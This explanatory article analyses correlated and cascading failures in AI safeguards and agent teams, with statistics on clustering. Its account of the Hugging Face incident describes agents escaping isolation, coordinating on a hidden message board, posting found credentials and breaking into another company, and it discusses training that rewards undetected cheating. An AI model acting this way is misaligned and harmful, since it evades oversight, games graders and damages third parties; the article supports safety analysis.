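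Some of those joint failures may have passed from the first agent to the second along with its work. But replacing the second agent with a different model significantly weakened the link between the two agents' failures, which suggests that shared blind spots were part of the cause. Choosing a different model from another vendor brought no further significant improvement. Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn that overlap figures like the 90% can misrank arrangements when the agents being compared fail at different rates.

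### Hard cases and common faults

Safeguards can fail together without having any fault in common, simply because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of dangerous requests are hard, and each safeguard misses half of these but only 0.5% of the rest. Each safeguard then misses about 1% overall. On any particular request, the safeguards fail independently of one another. Yet the chance that five of them all miss is about

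0.01 × 0.5^5 ≈ 0.0003,

or 3 in 10,000, because nearly all the joint misses happen on hard requests.

Adding layers reduces the risk from hard requests, whereas it is nearly useless against a common fault under the beta-factor model. Each additional layer halves the risk, and ten layers would bring it down to about 1 in 100,000. The company could also send hard requests to a person, if it can recognise them. But the failure rate depends on what people ask. If the share of hard requests rose from 1% to 5%, the stack would fail five times as often.

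Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They recorded which of 100 types of harmful request got past each of seven safeguards around an open language model, then measured how closely the failures matched. Among pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, a separate network trained to recognise harmful content, 71% of the association arose because some requests were harder for every defence. On a second, more cautious model, difficulty accounted for about half that share. The study did not give the safeguards identical prompts, so its figures cannot be used to estimate the chance that a whole stack misses the same prompt.

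In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) compared models' answers to 27,842 test questions and found a median agreement of 0.50 beyond chance. After adjusting for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation was −0.02, though a small dependence remained in a separate panel of ten systems. High agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of a common fault unless it has been adjusted for difficulty.

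### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers also combine techniques for making a model itself behave safely. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten techniques each had a 10% chance of failure and failed independently, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion. If their failures always coincided, the chance would still be 10%.

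To see which case is closer to the truth, they judged seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model supplies the ratings
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model

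Dung and Mai judged all three techniques vulnerable to the same five conditions: extreme or sudden gains in capability, a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour, narrow training that causes misbehaviour in many other areas, tasks that are as hard to check as to do, and safety training that generalises badly to new situations. A developer who used all three might therefore have much less protection than three techniques that failed independently would provide.

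Other combinations of safety techniques share fewer causes of failure. In AI debate, two models argue in front of a human judge, while representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. Dung and Mai found that only bad generalisation from safety training clearly threatens both. They note that it is still unclear whether debate works in practice or whether the two techniques are compatible.

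The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and call the analysis exploratory. Two techniques that share a weakness could fail in the same circumstances, but the ratings don't show how likely those circumstances are. Some ratings are also debatable. In the paper's summary table, the researchers rate iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a task into parts for weaker AI systems, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that the AI systems involved may be prone to both.

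### Certifying a system without assuming independence

An operator who doubts that failures are independent can still calculate a guaranteed minimum success rate, but it may be too low to be useful. Suppose a mission succeeds only if all four of its agents do, and each agent has a 75% success rate. If their failures are independent, the mission's success rate is 0.75^4, or about 32%. Without assuming independence, the guaranteed minimum is one minus the sum of the failure rates, which is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, because the agents' failures could all fall on different missions, leaving no mission without a failure.

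Statisticians often respond by fitting a model of how the failures depend on one another. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the model has the wrong form, more data can make the results more misleading. The confidence interval narrows around the model's estimate and eventually excludes the true reliability, and nothing in the output reveals the error.

Their alternative is to run the agents together and measure how often various groups of them succeed or fail on the same mission. They put a confidence range around each measured rate, then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the lowest overall reliability that fits all the ranges. In a test with four stages, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed minimum from 25% to 41% and cut the range of possible reliabilities by 86%. Four stages have four individual rates, six pairs and four groups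 of three, so the gain presumably came from adding the groups of three, which provide information that pairs don't.

This kind of certificate covers only conditions like those in the test runs. After a model update, the operator would have to measure the joint rates again.

### When independence overstates the risk

Positive dependence makes it more likely that every component fails and less likely that at least one does. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk of a stack of safeguards, which lets harm through only if every layer fails, but overstates the risk of a chain of steps, which breaks if any step fails. For the same reason, when one fault affects every part of a system, assuming independence overstates the chance that at least one part exceeds its risk budget.

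Run-time checks on agents can have the same problem. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is about to send the contents of two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives the messages a 45% and a 25% chance of containing confidential information, and the operator wants to block the transfer if the chance that at least one is confidential exceeds 50%. Assuming independence, the combined risk is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or 59%, so the system blocks the transfer. If the second message is confidential only when the first one is, the risk is 45% and the transfer should go ahead. If the two are never confidential together, the risk is 70%.

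Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper bound on the risk that holds however the failures are correlated. This guards against underestimating the risk but blocks some harmless actions. Operators can make the bound less conservative by adding information, for example that two complementary tools tend to fail on different inputs.

Safeguards that miss different problems can be safer together than independence predicts. If one filter misses only problems in long documents and another misses only problems in short ones, they never miss the same problem. If each has a 1% failure rate, multiplying the two gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but the true rate is zero. Developers can aim for this by designing each new safeguard around the known weaknesses of the existing ones.

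### A floor that a larger fleet does not lower

When a company runs many AI agents, good results from some can offset bad results from others. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that this works only for the part of the risk that is specific to each agent. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the views in the paper are their own.

In their model, the harm from each agent in a given period has two parts. One is specific to that agent and averages μ, and the other comes from a shock to the AI model that all the agents share, such as a bad update. With probability p, the shock adds M to the harm from every agent, and otherwise it adds nothing. As the fleet grows, the agent-specific harm per agent averages out to μ, but the shock does not average out because it hits every agent at once.

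Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst fraction of periods. If that fraction is w, and the shock is rarer than w, the expected shortfall per agent in a very large fleet approaches

μ + Mp/w,

while the ordinary average is only μ + Mp.

For example, suppose that each agent causes an average of $50 of independent harm a month, and that in 1% of months a shared fault adds $1,000 per agent. The average across all months is $60 per agent. Among the worst 5% of months, one in five has the shared fault, so the average harm is $50 + $200 = $250 per agent. Adding more agents cannot bring that average below $250. If the same $60 came entirely from independent incidents, the average for the worst months would fall towards $60 as the fleet grew.

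The result assumes that a shock can hit every agent, but the model does not estimate how often this happens. With a shock probability of one in a million, the extra $190 in the example would shrink to about two cents. Nagaraj and Lee say that all their numbers are illustrative and that estimating real ones is the main unsolved problem. The mathematics is well established in banking, where a recession can hit a whole portfolio of loans, though analysts also have to separate shared causes from defaults that spread between firms.

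Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this floor and that companies should limit their dependence on any one model. The benefit depends on how widely they spread the risk. If the fleet in the example were split evenly between two models with independent faults, shocks would be half as large but twice as frequent. Nearly all shocks would still fall within the worst 5% of months, so the expected shortfall would stay at $250. With ten such models, the expected shortfall would drop to about $159. Real models would probably provide less protection because models from different companies already share many errors.

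### Insurers and accumulated losses

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the danger that one event will trigger claims on many policies. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim for an AI failure. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million only about once in 600 years. If 5% of each company's risk comes from a fault that hits all of them at once, the expected payout is still $10 million a year, but about once in 2,000 years the insurer will owe $1 billion.

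*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means many companies rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic. Correlation is harder to spot because no single outage reveals it, and it may become visible only as similar claims or lawsuits build up at unrelated companies.

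The University of St.Gallen's announcement *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that failures could spread across entire industries. The report's main example of a shared dependency is the faulty cybersecurity update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024. That incident did not involve AI, but it shows how far a single update can reach. The report recommends that companies map the AI they depend on beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they could switch to an alternative.

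Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a large reinsurer, has warned that reliance on a small number of cloud and AI providers could cause losses to accumulate across cyber, liability and business-interruption insurance, according to Global Reinsurance. An insurer that checks each type of policy separately could underestimate the total it would owe after one failure.

Insurers have a commercial interest in these warnings, which can help them sell cover or justify higher premiums and more exclusions. They also have good reason to study accumulation, because they lose money when they underestimate it. But the Zurich report rests on expert opinion rather than measured losses, and 36 of the 50 people its researchers interviewed were Zurich executives. Insurers' contracts have so far changed less than the warnings might suggest. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that insurers including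 QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions.

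## How one AI failure triggers the next

AI failures also cluster through triggering, in which one failure raises the chance of others. Preventing the first failure then prevents some of the later ones too, whereas if a faulty update makes ten systems fail, preventing the first failure does nothing for the other nine. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for companies that run several AI agents together. A "cascading reliability failure" spreads from agent to agent, while "monoculture collapse" happens when agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. The paper also describes conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently.

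One failure can trigger another in at least four ways. An error can stay in an agent's working context and cause mistakes in its later steps. It can also pass to other agents, which then build on it. Agents can copy a workaround that another agent found. Training can also reward a failure that nobody noticed, which makes that failure more common.

### Errors that stay in an agent's context

Before each step, a language-model agent reads its context, which contains its instructions, earlier steps and tool results. A false statement in the context can affect every later step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting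 that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them attempts to answer research questions. A Claude model read each run in full and identified the earliest error that led to the failure. In the main collection of 88 runs, that error typically appeared 18% of the way through. The agents kept and reused the error in 74 of the 95 runs. In 34 runs, a second, unrelated error also contributed to the failure, so triggering does not explain everything that went wrong.

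The agents often had the information they needed to recover. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued as before. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption, and the same problem recurred.

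Because every run in the sample failed, these figures cannot show how often agents recover from early mistakes. Successful runs might contain many errors that the agents fixed. The study also did not have humans check the Claude model's labels, although in 59% of the 88 runs, the error it picked was within one step of the one human annotators had marked as decisive. The two need not match exactly, since an early error can lead to a later, decisive one.

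An error that stays in an agent's context can make further errors more likely, which concentrates errors in fewer tasks. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps while its context is clean, and on 5% once the context contains an error. Over tasks of 100 steps, it averages about 2.5 errors per task, but 37% of tasks have none and the rest average almost four. If errors occurred independently at the same average rate, only 8% of tasks would be free of errors.

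### False premises that pass between agents

When agents work as a team, one agent's output becomes part of another's context. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of a false claim through a team much as epidemiologists model an infection. In each round, an agent that has accepted the claim has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its messages, and a chance δ of dropping it. This β is unrelated to the beta factor for shared failures.

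Let s be the list of each agent's probability of accepting the claim, and let A be a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 elsewhere. While few agents have accepted the claim, each round changes the list to approximately

(1 − δ)s + βAs.

The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly accept it. Repeating this step many times makes the probabilities grow or shrink by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the table, also called its spectral radius. The claim therefore spreads if

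βρ(A) > δ.

Suppose β is 10% and δ is 30%. If five agents all read one another's messages, ρ(A) is 4, and the claim spreads because 0.1 × 4 is more than 0.3. If one of the five is a manager and the other four communicate only with the manager, ρ(A) is 2 and the claim dies out.

The threshold describes sustained growth, so it can miss an error that does its damage in a single pass. In a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the previous agent's output, ρ(A) is zero, which indicates no sustained growth. But an error can still pass from the first agent to the last and ruin the final answer.

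Xie and colleagues tested how far an error would spread in six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and giving some agents the job of reviewing the work did not reliably stop it. The spread also depended on where the error started. In two frameworks with a central manager, an error planted with the manager reached all the agents, while an error planted with a worker reached 10% of them in one framework and 16% in the other.

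The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 2.5% per round, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had accepted it. This may be partly because the researchers put the claim in the agents' instructions, which developers train models to follow. When Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages, without making them sound authoritative, the claims seldom reached the final product, though in one setting they reached it in 47% of runs.

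In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the harm from errors that spread with the harm from a shared cause. They gave the same kinds of error either to every agent in a team or to just one. They tested three open Qwen models in six team arrangements, on questions that required combining facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did.

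In these tests, a shared error did several times as much damage as one that had to spread. But Yu and colleagues measured the team's final answer, which can be right even if several agents have accepted the error. In the shared case, the agent that writes the answer may also read the error directly, so the error does not have to spread.

### Errors that fade along a chain

Other experiments have found that errors weaken as they pass between agents. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent after the first received the original question and all earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into separate factual claims and scored them from 0 (well supported by the evidence) to 1 (unsupported).

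Jamshidi and colleagues found the opposite of a cascade: each extra agent in a chain left the answer with less unsupported material on average. The average score for unsupported material fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in chains of three, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two. They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. About 55% of the transitions corrected or weakened an unsupported claim, and only 7% made one worse.

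The agents achieved some of this by cutting material. Another 15% of transitions deleted a claim or "corrected" something that was already right. Along the three-agent chains, later answers contained fewer unsupported claims, but factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The order of the models may explain part of the improvement. GPT-5.3 appears to have always come first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, because LLaMA's overall score, 0.272413, is the same as the score of the last agent in the three-agent chains, and GPT-5.3's overall score is exactly the average of the two first-agent scores. LLaMA might have scored just as well answering the questions on its own.

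A comparison with a single model suggests that revision helps. When one model revised its own answer, the score was 0.371, better than the 0.418 for a single unrevised answer. If both tests used the same model, revision alone achieved about a third of the full three-agent chain's improvement.

These results are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues because the two experiments started with different errors. Jamshidi and colleagues followed mistakes that the models made naturally, and gave each later agent the original question to check them against. Xie and colleagues planted a plausible claim in an agent's instructions, where the other agents had little reason to doubt it.

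They also measured different things. An average over many claims can fall even if a few claims spread widely, and a few large clusters can account for most of the variation in incident counts. The 7% of transitions that made a claim worse could matter more for estimating the risk of a bad month than the 55% that improved one. The averages do not show whether the same few claims kept getting worse from agent to agent.

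### Workarounds that spread: the Hugging Face incident

Agents can also copy successful ways around a restriction. The fullest public record of this comes from OpenAI, whose agents in July 2026 broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, and an unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents shared discoveries on a message board they improvised inside a software-package store.

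The technical report from OpenAI traces the board back to training runs two months earlier:

- On May 8, an agent could not open the files that its task required. While looking for a way around this, it happened to leave a file in the package store.
- On May 12, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Agents began finding such notes the next day and adding their own, which created the message board.
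- By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at around the same time.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to the board again, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue.
- On July 4, heavy use by agents knocked out the store. OpenAI took it offline the next day, and the rebuild erased the board.
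- On July 8, a day after the tests resumed, agents set up a new board by a different method.
- On July 10, an agent posted 14 Hugging Face access credentials that it had found in a public dataset. Agents broke into the company's systems over the next three days.
- On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in the following day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) measured how far the activity spread. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and had access to the agents' messages and written reasoning. More than 50 agents joined the main July board within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents had joined the attack, which an operator could count as one incident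 or as 700.

Agents passed a false claim to one another along with the workarounds. Many had already found the answers that the test required, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and many agents kept working on the attack for days with no effect on their scores.

### Separating the shared causes from the triggering

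Shared causes pushed the agents in the same direction. Most of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model, and many had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

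These causes could produce similar failures without any contact between agents. On July 9, one agent gained unauthorised control of the machine hosting its test environment. A second agent independently did the same later that night, so stopping the first would not have stopped the second.

Other failures clearly depended on earlier ones. Agents used credentials that another agent had posted, and agents in separate tests reproduced a break-in technique after its first use. OpenAI describes an agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real systems. It paused, but when another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission and continued. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, so reading it did not always lead to a further failure.

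The board's return in July shows the difference between the two kinds of cause. The rebuild erased the messages through which one failure had led to others, but the tests resumed with the same research model and the same unsolved tasks, and agents started again after about a day. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the model while the first board existed, and that experience may have made a second one more likely.

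The counts cannot show how many failures each earlier failure caused. About 58% of the agents on the main board joined the attack, but those agents had mostly found the board while already looking for ways to cheat, so they might have behaved badly without it. Activity also rose partly because OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, and fell after many runs ended on July 12. To measure the board's effect, researchers would need to compare agents with the same model and tasks, some with access to the board and some without.

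### Training that rewards an unnoticed failure

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. Bengio warned that this also reinforces any cheats the grader misses. In one OpenAI training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward.

OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity and found that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task became more common during one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of exercises that trained agents to work together using an approved tool.

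Cheating can quickly become common when training rewards it more often than honest work. As a simplified example, suppose an AI model cheats on 1% of attempts, and cheating earns the reward 90% of the time while honest work earns it 30% of the time. If each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to the rewards they earned, the odds of cheating triple every round. After five rounds, the model cheats on 71% of attempts. If the grader caught two-thirds of the cheats that now succeed, cheating would earn the reward no more often than honest work and would stay at 1% of attempts.

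Real training algorithms adjust a model in more complicated ways, but they also favour whatever earns more reward. This makes impossible tasks especially risky. Honest work on them never earns the reward, so every rewarded attempt is a cheat. Even if the grader catches nearly all the cheats, training will reinforce the few it misses.

Training also turns triggered failures into a shared cause of further failures. A habit learned in training affects every copy of the model, including copies that never communicate, whereas a false note on a message board affects only the agents that read it. The habit also remains after the note is erased. OpenAI's evidence for this is suggestive, since its monitors found the behaviour in hindsight and a more capable model might have probed its surroundings more often even without the rewards. The company says only that the rewards may have contributed.

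### What makes errors grow or fade

Whether a cluster keeps growing depends largely on its branching ratio, the average number of new incidents that each incident directly triggers. If an agent's error reaches five other agents and each has a 10% chance of repeating it, the ratio is 0.5 and clusters tend to die out. If the error reaches 30 agents with the same chance of repeating it, the ratio is 3 and clusters tend to grow. On a board where 1,200 agents read every post, the ratio would reach 1 if, on average, just one of those readers copied each failure. In practice, few agents would read every post, but a shared board can still spread errors that agents rarely copy.

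Limiting which AI agents read each other's output is one way to contain errors, though it also limits useful cooperation. A central manager agent can stop individual workers' errors from spreading, as in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, but the manager's own errors then reach every worker.

Outside evidence can help agents drop a false claim. In the study by Jamshidi and colleagues, a single model that could consult retrieved documents scored 0.333 for unsupported claims, compared with 0.418 for a model without them, and its accuracy was slightly higher. Scores also varied by subject, averaging 0.265 for photosynthesis and 0.487 for black holes, perhaps because some subjects offer firmer facts to check against.

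Checking for errors prevents them from spreading only if someone or something acts on the result. Xie and colleagues built a filter that compares each claim with confirmed information and blocks claims that conflict with it. Depending on how strict it was, the filter kept a planted error out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs on average. When they removed parts of the filter one at a time, a version that flagged false claims without blocking them kept the error out in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no filter.

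Restarting an agent from an earlier point may not prevent it from failing again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restarted agent would probably have made the same mistake. They judged that an independent checker that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74% of the failures, but they did not rerun the tasks with such a checker.

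## The extremal index, a measure of how extreme events bunch

The extremal index, written θ (theta), measures how strongly incidents cluster on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator can measure it before knowing whether the incidents share a cause or trigger one another. The index is roughly one divided by the average cluster size, and it equals 1 when extreme events occur singly. The coding agent whose incidents came in clusters averaging 4 therefore has an index of about 0.25.

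### Fewer chances of an extreme day

Suppose an operator records the costliest error that an AI agent makes each day, and on 1% of days that error costs more than $10,000. If the days are independent, the chance that a year passes without such a day is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%. In general, let F(u) be the chance that one observation is at or below a threshold u. The largest of N independent observations is at or below u only if all of them are, so the chance of that is F(u)^N.

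When costly days cluster, a year contains fewer separate chances of one. For a wide range of dependent series and high thresholds, the formula needs only one change:

P(max ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(Nθ).

N dependent observations have the same chance of all staying below the threshold as Nθ independent ones. If θ is 0.25, the agent's 365 days count as about 91 independent days, and the chance of a year without a $10,000 error rises to about 40%.

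Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some Variations on the Extremal Index*, trace the idea to several early papers that found this pattern in one example after another. They credit the statistician Ross Leadbetter with making it precise. In Leadbetter's 1983 definition, the record gets longer while the threshold rises, so that the expected number of observations above it stays at some value τ (tau). The series has extremal index θ if, whatever the value of τ, the chance of no observation above the threshold approaches

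exp(−θτ).

This formula shows why 1/θ is the average cluster size. If clusters arrive as a Poisson process, the chance of having none is exp(−expected number of clusters), so the expected number of clusters must be θτ. The expected number of high observations is τ, so each cluster contains τ/(θτ) = 1/θ of them on average. *Inference for the Limiting Cluster Size Distribution of Extreme Values* (Robert, 2009) describes the theorem behind this step, that high values eventually behave like a compound Poisson process. It also cites a few exceptions in which 1/θ differs from the average cluster size.

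A simple example is a dashboard that shows the worst error of the past three days. Even if the errors are independent, each very severe one stays on the dashboard for three days, so high readings come in threes and θ is 1/3.

Ordinary day-to-day correlation is a poor guide to θ. Buriticá and colleagues consider a series in which each value is φ (phi) times the previous one plus fresh random noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the most extreme values occur singly and θ is 1, even when φ is 0.8. If the noise has heavy tails, meaning that huge values are more common, the index for the size of the values is

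θ = 1 − |φ|^α,

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With φ at 0.8, θ is 0.59 for α = 4 and 0.36 for α = 2. A huge shock in a heavy-tailed series often lands so far above the threshold that 80% of it is still above the threshold the next day.

### Conditions for using it

The theory needs three conditions:

- The series is stationary, which means that the chances of high values and the way they depend on one another stay the same throughout the record.
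- Dependence fades, so that extreme events far apart in time are almost independent.
- Clusters end. Once the series has crossed the threshold, it does not stay above it for too long.

AI systems can break all three. A model update in June may change the incident rate, which would violate stationarity. If an agent keeps rereading a false entry in a patient's file, the errors could continue until someone corrects the file, so the cluster has no natural end.

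### Estimating θ from twelve incidents

Suppose an operator's log for one year has incidents on days 20, 21, 23, 24, 150, 151, 152, 155, 156, 300, 302 and 303. The operator's definition of an incident takes the place of the threshold. Most people would see three clusters, of 4, 5 and 3 incidents. Statisticians can estimate θ from such a log in several ways.

The **blocks method** divides the year into blocks of equal length, then divides the number of blocks that contain an incident by the number of incidents. With 28-day blocks, three blocks contain incidents, so the estimate is 3/12, or 0.25. With 30-day blocks, boundaries just after days 150 and 300 split two of the clusters, so five blocks contain incidents and the estimate rises to 5/12, or 0.42.

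*A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index* (Robert, Segers and Ferro, 2008) reduces this problem by moving a window through the record one day at a time. The method sets the share of windows without an incident equal to exp(−θτ), where τ is the average number of incidents per window, and solves for θ. For 30-day windows, 243 of the 336 windows are empty and τ is 1, so θ = −ln(243/336), or 0.32. For 28-day windows, θ is 0.33. Robert and colleagues prove that in large samples the sliding version varies less than the fixed-block version.

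The **runs estimator** starts a new cluster whenever at least a chosen number of days pass without an incident, then divides the number of clusters by the number of incidents. In this log, a seven-day gap gives three clusters and an estimate of 0.25. This is also the share of incidents followed by at least seven days without another, so θ can be read as the chance that an incident is the last in its cluster. Any gap from 3 to 125 days gives the same estimate, but a one-day gap gives six clusters and an estimate of 0.5.

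**Intervals.** Christopher Ferro and Johan Segers published a method in 2003 that needs no choice of block or gap. It uses the times between successive incidents, rescaled so that their average is 1. For rare events, a share 1 − θ of these times shrinks to zero, because they fall within clusters. The rest are the waits between clusters, which follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. An exponential time with that mean has an average square of 2/θ², so the average square of all the times is θ × 2/θ² = 2/θ. Rearranging gives

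θ = 2 × (average time)² / (average squared time).

Markovich and Rodionov (2020), in *Threshold Selection for Extremal Index Estimation*, give the version with a correction for small samples. If T is each time in days and L is how many there are,

θ = 2[Σ(T − 1)]² / [L × Σ(T − 1)(T − 2)].

An estimate above 1 counts as 1, and a slightly different formula applies if no time is longer than two days. The 11 times between the twelve incidents are 1, 2, 1, 126, 1, 1, 3, 1, 144, 2 and 1 days. The first sum is 272 and the second is 35,808, so the estimate is 2 × 272² / (11 × 35,808), or about 0.38.

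Almost all of that result comes from the two long waits of 126 and 144 days. If the middle cluster had come 100 days earlier, the intervals estimate would have been 0.23, while the runs estimate would still be 0.25.

**K-gaps.** Mária Süveges and Anthony Davison proposed a variation in 2010. Subtract K days from every time between incidents, and replace any negative result with zero. Let C be the number of times that remain above zero, and let S be their sum multiplied by the share of days with an incident. The estimate is the θ that makes the observed times most probable, which means the one that maximises

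(L − C) ln(1 − θ) + 2C ln θ − θS.

With K = 7, only the two long waits remain above zero, so C is 2, S is about 8.4 and the estimate is 0.20. This is lower than the runs estimate partly because only two waits separate the three clusters. With K = 1, some of the short times within clusters also remain, and the estimate is 0.49.

| Method | Setting | Estimate of θ | Average cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
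| Blocks | 28 days | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Blocks | 30 days | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Sliding blocks | 30 days | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Runs | 7-day gap | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Runs | 1-day gap | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Intervals | none needed | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| K-gaps | K = 7 | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| K-gaps | K = 1 | 0.49 | 2.1 |

Twelve incidents are too few to estimate θ precisely. If cluster sizes vary as much as a geometric distribution with mean 4, the average size of three clusters has a standard error of 2. One standard error either side of the runs estimate therefore covers average sizes from 2 to 6, or values of θ from about 0.5 down to 0.17. Still, every estimate in the table is far below 1, so the operator can be confident that the incidents cluster.

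### Choosing the threshold and the gap

In *A nonparametric estimator of the extremal index*, Cai (2019) calls these choices "notoriously difficult". A high threshold leaves few events, so the estimate is imprecise, while a low threshold brings in ordinary events, which may cluster differently from extreme ones. An operator who counts every minor formatting error will have plenty of data, but the estimate may be a poor guide to how database deletions cluster.

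Markovich and Rodionov write that the threshold is usually chosen by taking one of the highest percentiles of the data, or by plotting the estimate against the threshold and looking for a flat stretch. They propose an automatic method that compares the longest waits between events with the exponential distribution that theory predicts, and picks a threshold where the mismatch is no larger than chance would produce. An older test selects the threshold and K together, but they report that it works satisfactorily only with at least 80 events above the threshold. At 12 incidents a year, an operator would need almost seven years to collect that many.

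The gap is easier to choose when the operator knows how long the cause of a failure can last. If engineers can always withdraw a faulty update within two days, an incident ten days later is probably the start of a new cluster. If an agent keeps notes for a month, incidents ten days apart may still be connected. Seismologists face a similar choice when they separate aftershocks from new earthquakes.

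Too short a gap splits clusters and makes the estimate of θ too high, which can lead an operator with a clean record to understate its risk. If the true index is 0.25 and the operator uses 0.5, the rule of three gives a bound on incidents half as large as it should be. When Robert and colleagues simulated sequences of 10,000 values with a known θ, their blocks estimates were also usually too high. The bias was smallest for blocks of intermediate length, and longer blocks made the estimates more variable.

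Cai's method uses the data to choose how far ahead to look. It calculates the share of high values followed by one quiet day, then by two quiet days, and so on. This share falls as the stretch gets longer and eventually levels off at θ. The method stops at the first point after which every further drop is smaller than 1/√k, where k is the number of high values. In the twelve-incident log, the share is 0.5 for one day, 0.33 for two and 0.25 for three or more. Both drops are smaller than 1/√12, or about 0.29, so the method treats them as noise and estimates θ as 0.5. With 1,200 incidents in the same pattern, the cut-off would be 0.03 and the estimate would be 0.25.

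### Market losses and heatwaves

Even a long record can leave θ uncertain. Robert and colleagues analysed daily returns on the FTSE 100, the main index of London share prices, from December 1968 to November 2001. They studied the largest losses because several in a row can do more financial damage than one alone. Their estimates settled near 1/3, so the worst days came in groups of about three. The intervals method gave slightly different estimates, which were compatible with 1/3 given sampling error.

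An earlier analysis of the same returns used a two-threshold method and produced index values about twice as high, which would mean an average cluster size of about 1.5. Even with almost 33 years of trading data, the choice of method changed the estimated cluster size by a factor of about two. An AI operator with one year of incidents should expect estimates from different methods to disagree at least as much.

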